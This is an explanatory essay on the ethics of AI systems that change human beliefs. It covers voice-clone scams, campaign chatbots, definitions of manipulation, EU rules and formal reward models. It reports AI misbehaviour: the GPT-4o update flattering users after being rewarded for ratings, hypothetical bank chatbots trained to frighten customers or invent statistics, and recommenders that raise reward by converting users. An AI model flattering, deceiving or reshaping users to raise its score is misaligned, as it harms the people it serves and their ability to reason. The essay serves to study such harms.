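# The ethics of AI-driven manipulation of human beliefs

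## How AI systems come to influence what people believe

AI systems now write, speak or select much of what people read and hear, and some of that output changes what people believe. Researchers in this field commonly define persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, though researchers disagree about which persuasion counts as manipulation. A chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory and a cloned voice that frightens someone into sending money both change what someone believes. The ethical debate is largely about what makes the second case wrong and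 which of the many cases in between resemble it.

Advertisers, campaigners and governments worked on persuasion long before computers. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) acknowledge that AI might add little to what these groups could already do. It could add more because it makes persuasive material cheap to produce, can answer each person individually, and can improve automatically from feedback on what worked.

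### Three routes to a changed belief

In the simplest case, a person uses AI to lie. One morning in May, a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico while her daughter was at work. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) also reports that in tests by the security firm McAfee, three seconds of recorded speech were enough to make a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. In such cases, the AI is a tool for faking the voice, and only the caller intends to deceive.

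An operator, meaning the company, campaign or other body that runs a chatbot, can also set it up to persuade. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns use such bots to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the firms behind these services train bots to sound like the candidate and to hold thousands of personal conversations at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, for use in later messages. Such a conversation doesn't have to include anything false, since a voter might simply learn the candidate's position on police reform.

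The third route is influence that nobody intends. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Among other changes, the company had begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes and identifies user ratings as a likely contributor. This is the developer's own diagnosis after the fact, and a controlled test might weight the causes differently, but no one has suggested that the company intended the model to flatter users.

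Jones and Bergen divide the risks into misuse, where someone intends harm, and misalignment, where harm arises without the user intending it. The phone scam is clearly misuse, and the GPT-4o update is clearly misalignment. Operators who set out to persuade are harder to classify, because their purposes range from fraud to public health. The third route also doesn't fit the ordinary notion of persuasion well, since that notion includes an aim. *Artificial Influence* (2023) therefore drops the requirement of intent and counts as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs.

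### Why a trained system does what raises its score

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It contains a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge. A second stage, post-training, turns it into something like an assistant.

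Operators can steer a trained assistant with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate a wider worry that companies could use system prompts or training to steer what millions of users believe, and do it far less clumsily.

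Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, score each response, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score that training increases is called the objective, or reward. It may come from checking an arithmetic answer against the correct one, from paid raters, from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or from a mixture.

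Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. Out of 100 users, 50 would give a thumbs-up to a reply that lists the plan's flaws, and 70 would give one to a reply that praises it. If approval is the only reward, each round of training makes praise a little more likely. The developers may have wanted the replies to be helpful, but the algorithm has access only to the score. Jones and Bergen describe the same problem with paid raters, who try to reward helpful replies but may reward replies that merely seem helpful.

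This tendency has limits, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally, and commercial developers combine many reward signals, some of which discourage flattery. According to OpenAI, its main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check before the April update.

Social media feeds rely on a different kind of program, the recommender system. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the core of such a system as a score s(u, i, c), the predicted value of showing item i to user u in context c, which includes things like the time of day and the device. The system computes this score for many items and shows those that score highest. The platform chooses what counts as value, usually engagement (clicks, replies, time spent, return visits).

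Twitter once published the formula it used to rank posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the system predicted the probability of each action a user might take on a post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A pleasant post with a 15% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. An infuriating post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so it appears higher in the feed. The formula does not account for whether a post is true. X, formerly Twitter, released newer code in January 2026 that still ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

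Platforms use clicks and views as an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a system fitted to them picks up more of what people react to than of what they would choose on reflection.

An AI system scored on human behaviour may serve people badly as they are, but a more troubling possibility is that it could raise its score by changing them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a recommender that would gain from making its users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged. The paper adds that a system with little power to alter people will probably have no such incentive, because trying would not improve its score. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much power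 current systems have.

### Belief, preference and behaviour

A belief is something a person holds true, a preference is something they want or like, and behaviour is what they do. In the kidnapping scam, the caller changed one belief, and Del Mastro's behaviour followed from a preference she already had, for her daughter's safety. A feed might instead give a user a taste for angrier videos without changing any of their factual beliefs.

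Political studies often measure a mixture of beliefs and preferences, which researchers usually call an attitude. For example, Velez and colleagues asked people whether the government should provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The answer depends both on what people believe the payment would do and on what they want society to look like. *Artificial Influence* uses the word differently, following the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues. It contrasts an opinion, a person's usual answer to a specific question, with an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid something. People can change their survey answers without changing how they vote, what they buy or who their friends are. The paper argues that changed attitudes are often more dangerous than changed opinions because they are closer to action.

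### How researchers measure a belief shift

Most trials ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after an exchange with an AI system, on a scale such as 0 to 100. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses the simplest measure, final belief minus initial belief. But answers also change for other reasons, such as the news or the experience of answering the same question twice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, therefore measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final agreement between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group who did not.

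An invented trial with 100 people in each group shows the arithmetic.

| Group | Average agreement before | Average agreement after | People who side with the statement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 62 | 60 of 100 |
| Conversation on another topic | 50 | 52 | 50 of 100 |

The first group moved 12 points, but the control group moved 2 without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 points. To compare trials that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 0.4 standard deviations.

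When the outcome is a yes or no, some studies report an odds ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 people agree with a statement after a persuasive conversation, compared with 50 of 100 in the control group. The odds of agreeing are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The number of people who agree is only 20% higher, though, not 50%. Odds ratios also grow quickly as agreement gets close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 90 people in 100 to 95 gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, even though it is half the size of the rise from 50 to 60.

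"Percentage points" is the unit most likely to mislead, because it means points of average agreement on the scale in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials but elsewhere means the number of people per hundred who end up on the other side. Velez and colleagues reported the effect of one openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points on a single question recoded as a yes-or-no vote, with neutral answers counted as no. The last figure sounds much larger than the others, but a modest average shift can move many people across a dividing line if they started close to it.

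An average also hides how a shift in belief is distributed. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten reversed completely, and the second seems much more likely to affect what people do later. The size of a shift also doesn't show how the system achieved it, since honest evidence and a clever lie can shift beliefs by the same amount. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* addresses this by scoring the methods separately, using a list of 42 persuasion strategies. It classes 11 of them as misaligned, including threats and impersonating an authority.

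### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use formal models to establish what an objective rewards. A common one is the causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect a system's choices, the user's state and the reward. If a path runs from the choices through the user's beliefs to the reward, the system may have an incentive to change those beliefs. Even a valid analysis of this kind can leave open whether any real system could exploit the path, or whether training would lead a system to do so.

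In training experiments, researchers reward a model for winning approval or persuading users and watch which behaviours become more common. They often use language models to simulate the users, because training requires many conversations and exposing real people to a possibly manipulative system is hard to justify. Such experiments can show that a reward produces flattery or deceit in a model, but not that the flattery or deceit would have worked on a person. The rewards are also usually cruder than the mix used to train commercial products.

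The best evidence about what changes people's actual beliefs comes from trials that randomly assign people to a persuasive system or to a control. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the system. This finding applies to the situation tested, typically a paid participant discussing a topic the researchers picked with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that these trials measure persuasion once a persuasive conversation is under way, and such conversations may be rare in ordinary use. They add that the trials could also understate the danger, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a commercial assistant may have information about its user and return to a subject for weeks.

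Field studies look at products in ordinary use, where any harm would occur, but it is hard to separate a product's effects from differences in who chooses to use it. If heavy users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to use it. Experiments inside a product settle such questions, but generally only the company can run them. Even published source code does not help much. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that outsiders could not tell from Twitter's code how far a paid subscription extends a post's reach, and that Twitter itself could know only if it had run the test.

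Case reports can show that a kind of manipulation has happened, but not how often. Del Mastro's five hours on the telephone prove that a faked voice can take over a person's judgement, but no one knows how many similar calls ended with the target hanging up. Counts of reported incidents are only somewhat better, since they rise with press interest as well as with the number of incidents, and Bengio and colleagues observe that embarrassment keeps many victims of AI-enabled fraud from reporting it. Surveys of the general public can supply a rate, but only for what people noticed, so they miss anyone who never discovered that a voice was fake.

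## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, influence that tricks them, or pressure that stops short of coercion.

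The proposals are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a bank's chatbot persuades a customer to open one of the bank's savings plans, which pays 4% interest and charges a fee for early withdrawal. It might do so in any of these ways:

- It gives true and complete reasons, including the fee and any better offers from other banks.
- It gives only true facts, but selects the ones that favour the plan and leaves out the fee.
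- It appeals to fear, asking her to picture herself at 75 and unable to heat her home.
- It invents a statistic, telling her that 83% of people without such a plan run out of money by 70.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision. The weaknesses include mental shortcuts that most people share, such as following the crowd, and individual vulnerabilities, such as a particular anxiety or a shortage of money.

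The definition fits how people react when they learn that someone manipulated them. They feel "played" because they discover that they misunderstood their own motives. The definition also separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both usually open, and it explains why data about individuals is so worrying. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenage users felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If an advertiser did time an advertisement to such a moment, the teenager would have no way of knowing why it appeared then.

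But some manipulation is done openly. *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk, 2022) collects examples from other philosophers. In one, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. His tactic is obvious, but she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, a worker is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret that he wants her to relapse, and she does.

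Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation when the customer sees through it, even though the salesman did the same thing. The definition would make the victim partly responsible for preventing manipulation and encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

One repair is to require only an attempt at concealment. This would cover the salesman, who tried and failed to conceal his influence. Susser and colleagues come close to this view. They call attempted concealment central to manipulation, but hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target stays unaware. They suspect that apparently open cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, but the worker with the drinks never tried to conceal anything.

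### Inducing a mistake

In a 1996 paper, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that manipulative action is an attempt to make another person's fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

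Noggle's approach handles emotion better than definitions that count any non-rational influence as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs work on people's feelings and may tell them nothing new, but few would call the pictures manipulative. On Noggle's approach, they aren't manipulative because smoking is dangerous and fear of it is appropriate.

Defining manipulation as causing false beliefs makes it difficult to account for pressure. When a teenager nags for a phone or a friend sulks until he gets his way, the target may believe nothing false and know exactly what is happening. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle therefore widens the definition to any influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulative pressure works by getting people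 to act against their own better judgement, which is a different kind of mistake from a false belief.

The entry concedes that this claim may not convince everyone. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging might have sensibly judged that a peaceful house was worth the money. The nagging still looks manipulative, but it is hard to find a mistake in the parent's decision. Some philosophers respond by accepting two kinds of manipulation, trickery and pressure, that share no defining feature. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that the entry discusses, gives up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. How closely a case resembles the clearest examples depends on features such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency.

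### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chooses a method. He defines manipulation as using a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons that person has to do so. The influencer doesn't have to hide anything or cause a false belief. The father chose guilt because it would keep his daughter at home, and he didn't care whether it helped her see how dangerous New York really was.

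Klenk originally called this "careless" influence. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many plan meticulously, so he now speaks of indifference.

The definition is most useful for designed products. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers would have sent the same ones even if the reminders did nothing to show users why meditating might be worth their time. The designers might have done so because they only wanted people to open the app more often.

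An obvious objection is that the definition is too broad, because most advertisers and many parents of small children would count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. His view is consistent, but if most selling is manipulation, then knowing that a chatbot manipulates its users doesn't help us much in deciding whether anyone should stop it.

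### The verdicts on the savings plan

We assume for now that the bank wrote each message itself and knows the statistic is false. The following shows whether each message is manipulative under each of the three definitions.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives complete reasons | No | No | Yes, if the bank would have used anything that sold the plan |
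| Selects true facts | Yes, if the customer can't easily tell that something is missing | Yes, if the missing fee leads her to misjudge the plan | Yes, if the bank chose the facts only because they sell |
| Appeals to fear | No, if she recognises the tactic | Yes, if the fear is out of proportion to her risk | Yes, if the bank chose fear only because it sells |
| Invents a statistic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

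The definitions differ most on the appeal to fear. A customer of 60 with no savings has good reason to be afraid, and a vivid picture might help her take a real danger seriously. The same picture would mislead a 25-year-old with a generous pension about her own situation. The hidden-influence definition, however, depends on whether the customer notices the tactic, and the indifference definition depends on why the bank chose it.

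Selective use of facts is hard to classify because any recommendation leaves something out. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when someone selects facts to support a case. If a bank's chatbot recommends a product to a customer without mentioning its fee, the omission seems manipulative because the fee could change her decision. Leaving out the bank's founding date would not seem manipulative. To judge the message, a person needs to know whether it is accurate, what the chatbot left out, and what this customer would have cared about.

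On Klenk's definition, two banks could send customers the same honest message, word for word and with complete reasons, and only one of them would be manipulating its customers. That might be right as an account of the banks' characters, but someone trying to measure manipulation from transcripts couldn't tell which bank was doing it.

### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception means causing someone to believe something false, usually on purpose. Most writers on AI treat it as only one form of manipulation, because manipulators can also say only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to stop you boarding a plane. It also points to true statements that carry false implications. A bank that leaves out a fee does roughly the same thing.

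Coercion removes a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. In the usual philosophical sense, the coercer makes the choice they want the only rational one. If a bank threatened to freeze a customer's current account unless she opened a savings plan, she could reason perfectly well and would still have to give in. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests, as a quick test, that influence is coercion if the person knows about it and does not assent to it. This test is too broad, because a daughter whose father guilt-trips her into not going to New York may know what he is doing and not assent to it, yet she could still go.

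A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them. For example, a bank's sign-up page might have the savings plan already ticked. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, recommend such defaults to encourage saving for retirement. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, whereas placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly exploits a bias without anyone noticing. They add that a manipulative nudge might still be justified if it does enough good.

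Defenders of nudging reply that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so choosing which food can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention some fact first, but that doesn't entitle its operator to pick whichever order sells the most savings plans.

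### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Now suppose the bank stops writing the messages and only rewards the chatbot for each savings plan it sells. Over many conversations, training makes frightening messages more common because they sell more plans. Nobody at the bank chose to frighten customers, and it is controversial whether the chatbot intends anything.

This is a serious problem for the definitions above. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's definition as requiring one too. A related puzzle is what makes a mental state faulty. If the standard is what the influencer thinks is faulty, as Noggle held in 1996, then an adviser who passes on a bad tip in good faith is not a manipulator, which seems right. But a chatbot may have no opinion to use as the standard. If the standard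 is objective, the chatbot's messages can count as manipulation, but then the sincere adviser's might too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to classify a chatbot's influence if the chatbot lacks intent. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the chatbot doesn't manipulate. One could also say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". On Klenk's definition, a system manipulates if it operates without any concern for revealing reasons. One could also call the system manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation.

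It is doubtful that manipulation strictly requires intent, even when people do it. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate another person just by wanting them to do something and being reckless about how to get them to do it. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She makes them feel guilty, and her behaviour seems manipulative, but she doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt.

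A sceptic can still object that a system with no intentions merely has side effects. A weather forecast may ruin someone's mood without manipulating them, and perhaps the chatbot's frightening messages are no different. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* helps to sort this out by separating four things that definitions of manipulation tend to combine:

- There is an incentive if influencing the person would raise the system's reward.
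- There is intent if it makes sense to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- There is covertness to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- There is harm if the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been, which requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened.

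The paper finds problems with definitions of manipulation that include intent and with those that leave it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. For example, a system that tries out messages at random might send one that is covert, harmful and increases its reward, and never do so again. A definition that counts this as manipulation seems too lax.

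Influence can be unplanned without being accidental, and this answers the sceptic fairly well. The forecast would be the same if it made nobody sad, but the chatbot's frightening messages became common because of their effect on customers. The paper describes a proposal by Kenton and colleagues that suggests how to check this. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. One could retrain the bank's chatbot on customers who close the chat whenever it frightens them. If the frightening messages then disappear, they depended on how customers reacted, and "side effect" describes them poorly. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* draws a similar boundary between accidental and non-accidental influence.

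The test will miss some cases, because a model can also pick up guilt trips from the novels and advertisements in its training text, without any reward for using them. Jones and Bergen call deception strategic if the system misleads people selectively, when its rewards or instructions favour doing so, and could otherwise give a true answer. The chatbot's 83% might be an ordinary error, of the kind language models make on all sorts of subjects, or a habit that training has strengthened because it sells plans. The customer ends up with the same false belief in either case, but the bank would need to fix different things.

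Klenk raises the more radical possibility that even a chatbot that gave complete reasons might be manipulating its users. If machines cannot grasp what a reason is, they cannot aim to reveal one. He supports this with a 2018 book's claim that most AI systems cannot understand causes. That claim is much harder to defend for current language models, which can explain causes and weigh reasons at length. And if all machine influence were manipulative, calling a chatbot manipulative would no longer distinguish an honest one from one that invents statistics.

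When testing systems, it seems reasonable to count influence as manipulative if it weakens people's reasoning and persists because it works, regardless of what happens inside the system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that talking about a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers from blame. In the bank's case, people decided to reward only sales.

### Process harm and outcome harm

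In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, define manipulative output without reference to intent. They count output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Their list of mechanisms to watch for includes cherry-picking and fearmongering.

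They then distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way a system influences someone, and outcome harm comes from what the person believes or does as a result. Either can occur without the other. If the chatbot gives complete reasons but the customer later loses her job and has to pay the fee for withdrawing her money early, she suffers an outcome harm but no process harm. If it invents the statistic, the bank has wronged her in how it persuaded her, even if the plan turns out to be a good purchase.

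Giving complete reasons counts as rational persuasion only if the customer can understand them. El-Sayed and colleagues treat arguments in unintelligible technical language as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. If a chatbot buried the fee in forty pages of legal terms, including the information would not be enough to make this rational persuasion.

If the customer laughs at the statistic and closes the chat, she has not suffered process harm as the 2024 paper describes it, because the system did not effectively bypass or counter her reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, holds that manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to subvert the person's reasoning. But "harm" is an awkward word for an attempt that had no effect, and it is clearer to say that the bank wronged her. Why it is wrong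 to treat people this way is a separate moral question.

Successful manipulation may not always reduce a person's autonomy, their capacity to govern their own life. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue against Susser and colleagues that someone can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated. They hold that anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy must show it with evidence.

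In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) first ask whether something is manipulation, then whether it is wrong. The second answer depends on whether the influence serves the user or a competing interest, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the decision, and how much power the other side has. In one example, similar to the bank's, a user asks a chatbot whether to start investing, and the chatbot has a hidden incentive either to encourage unnecessary spending or to guide the user towards responsible decisions. Both incentives are hidden, but encouraging unnecessary spending seems worse.

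El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process for practical reasons. Outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Developers can also read a model's messages before they release the model, but they can't observe in advance how those messages will affect millions of people.

### How laws and developers draw the line

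European rules define harmful manipulation mostly by its results. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The paper puts the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the same category.

A 2023 draft of the ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, set several conditions. The system had to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person had to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision had to cause significant harm or be likely to. The words "or the effect" suggest that nobody needed to intend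 the distortion, though "purposefully" suggests that intent was required.

Under a rule like this, the bank's invented statistic would probably be lawful if it cost the customer a small withdrawal fee, but unlawful if it cost her most of her savings. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, might still apply. The threshold has a sensible purpose, since few people want regulators to investigate every pushy advertisement. But it fits AI systems badly in one respect, because a chatbot can do a small harm to a very large number of people, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* warns that such harms may add up to a large one for society.

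Older laws differ on whether manipulation requires intent, as philosophers do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports that manipulating a financial market requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent either, but courts still treat it as key evidence. That could make cases against a self-taught chatbot hard to win even where the law doesn't require intent.

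Developers also began with outcomes. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues cited the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of rules against harmful outcomes, such as content that may encourage self-harm, and noted that companies had largely neglected process. Since then, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in documents describing their models and how they should behave.

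Google DeepMind goes further and tests for both kinds of harm. Its definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, but it doesn't try to establish whether a model deliberates. Instead, it counts manipulative cues in the model's messages and measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, as proxies for process harm and outcome harm respectively. It used this method for the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. Neither measure can replace the other, because in its experiments the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. A frightening message from the bank's chatbot could therefore count against the model in Google DeepMind's tests even if it persuaded no one, while Article 5 would apply only if significant harm was at least likely.

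## Formal models of why an objective can reward changing the user

It is hard to tell whether a deployed product could raise its reward by influencing its users, because that depends on how users would respond to behaviour the system may never have tried. Researchers therefore build small mathematical models in which they specify the reward and how the user changes, then work out which behaviour gets the most reward.

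### Scoring a person who changes

Reinforcement-learning problems are standardly described as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

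A single fixed reward function assumes that people go on wanting the same things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
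- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

At each step, the system acts, and both the world and the person may change. The same step can have several scores because a person may hate it in one cognitive state but enjoy it in another.

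To compare policies, one can pick a single θ and let R_θ score every step, even the steps at which the person is in some other state. If one policy comes out best whichever θ does the scoring, that policy is the natural choice. If no policy does, the problem is normatively ambiguous. In symbols, there is no policy π such that, for every θ in Θ,

π ∈ argmax_π′ E_π′ [ Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where the sum runs over all steps up to the horizon H. In a normatively ambiguous problem, someone has to decide which version of the person the system should satisfy.

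### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
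| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

A system could also maximise the sum of rewards as Bob feels them at the time, Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning approximately follow it, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Bob starts in his natural state, so under this objective the first conspiracy video subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100.

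| Horizon | Never show it, as felt at the time | Always show it, as felt at the time | Always show it, as natural Bob would score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over a horizon of H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H points and converting him earns 100H − 200, so converting him earns more whenever H is greater than two. A stronger initial objection only means that conversion requires a longer horizon to earn more. If natural Bob scored the first video at −1,000, conversion would still earn more over 13 or more steps.

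Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it could without changing them, every optimal policy changes them when the horizon is long enough. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but the arithmetic is similar.

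Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off converted assumes that we can add up a person's rewards over time, and that 100 points from converted Bob mean the same as 100 from natural Bob. A second example makes this defence of the real-time objective harder to accept. Before a change, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Afterwards, the person gives 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore favours an intervention that neither version wants, only because the changed person scores both options higher.

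A defender could accept even this by arguing that a person who enjoys everything more is better off. But that is a substantive moral position, and an engineer who uses total clicks as the objective has adopted it without arguing for it.

### Why scoring by the original preferences doesn't solve it

An obvious fix is to score every step by the person's initial preferences. Natural Bob would then be safe, because converting him would lose 100 points per step.

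But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever. If he stopped believing the theories, the system would score higher by converting him again, regardless of what he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because a Bob whom the system has kept converted will ask for more conspiracy content. The paper's more realistic example is a therapy chatbot fitted to a patient who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them.

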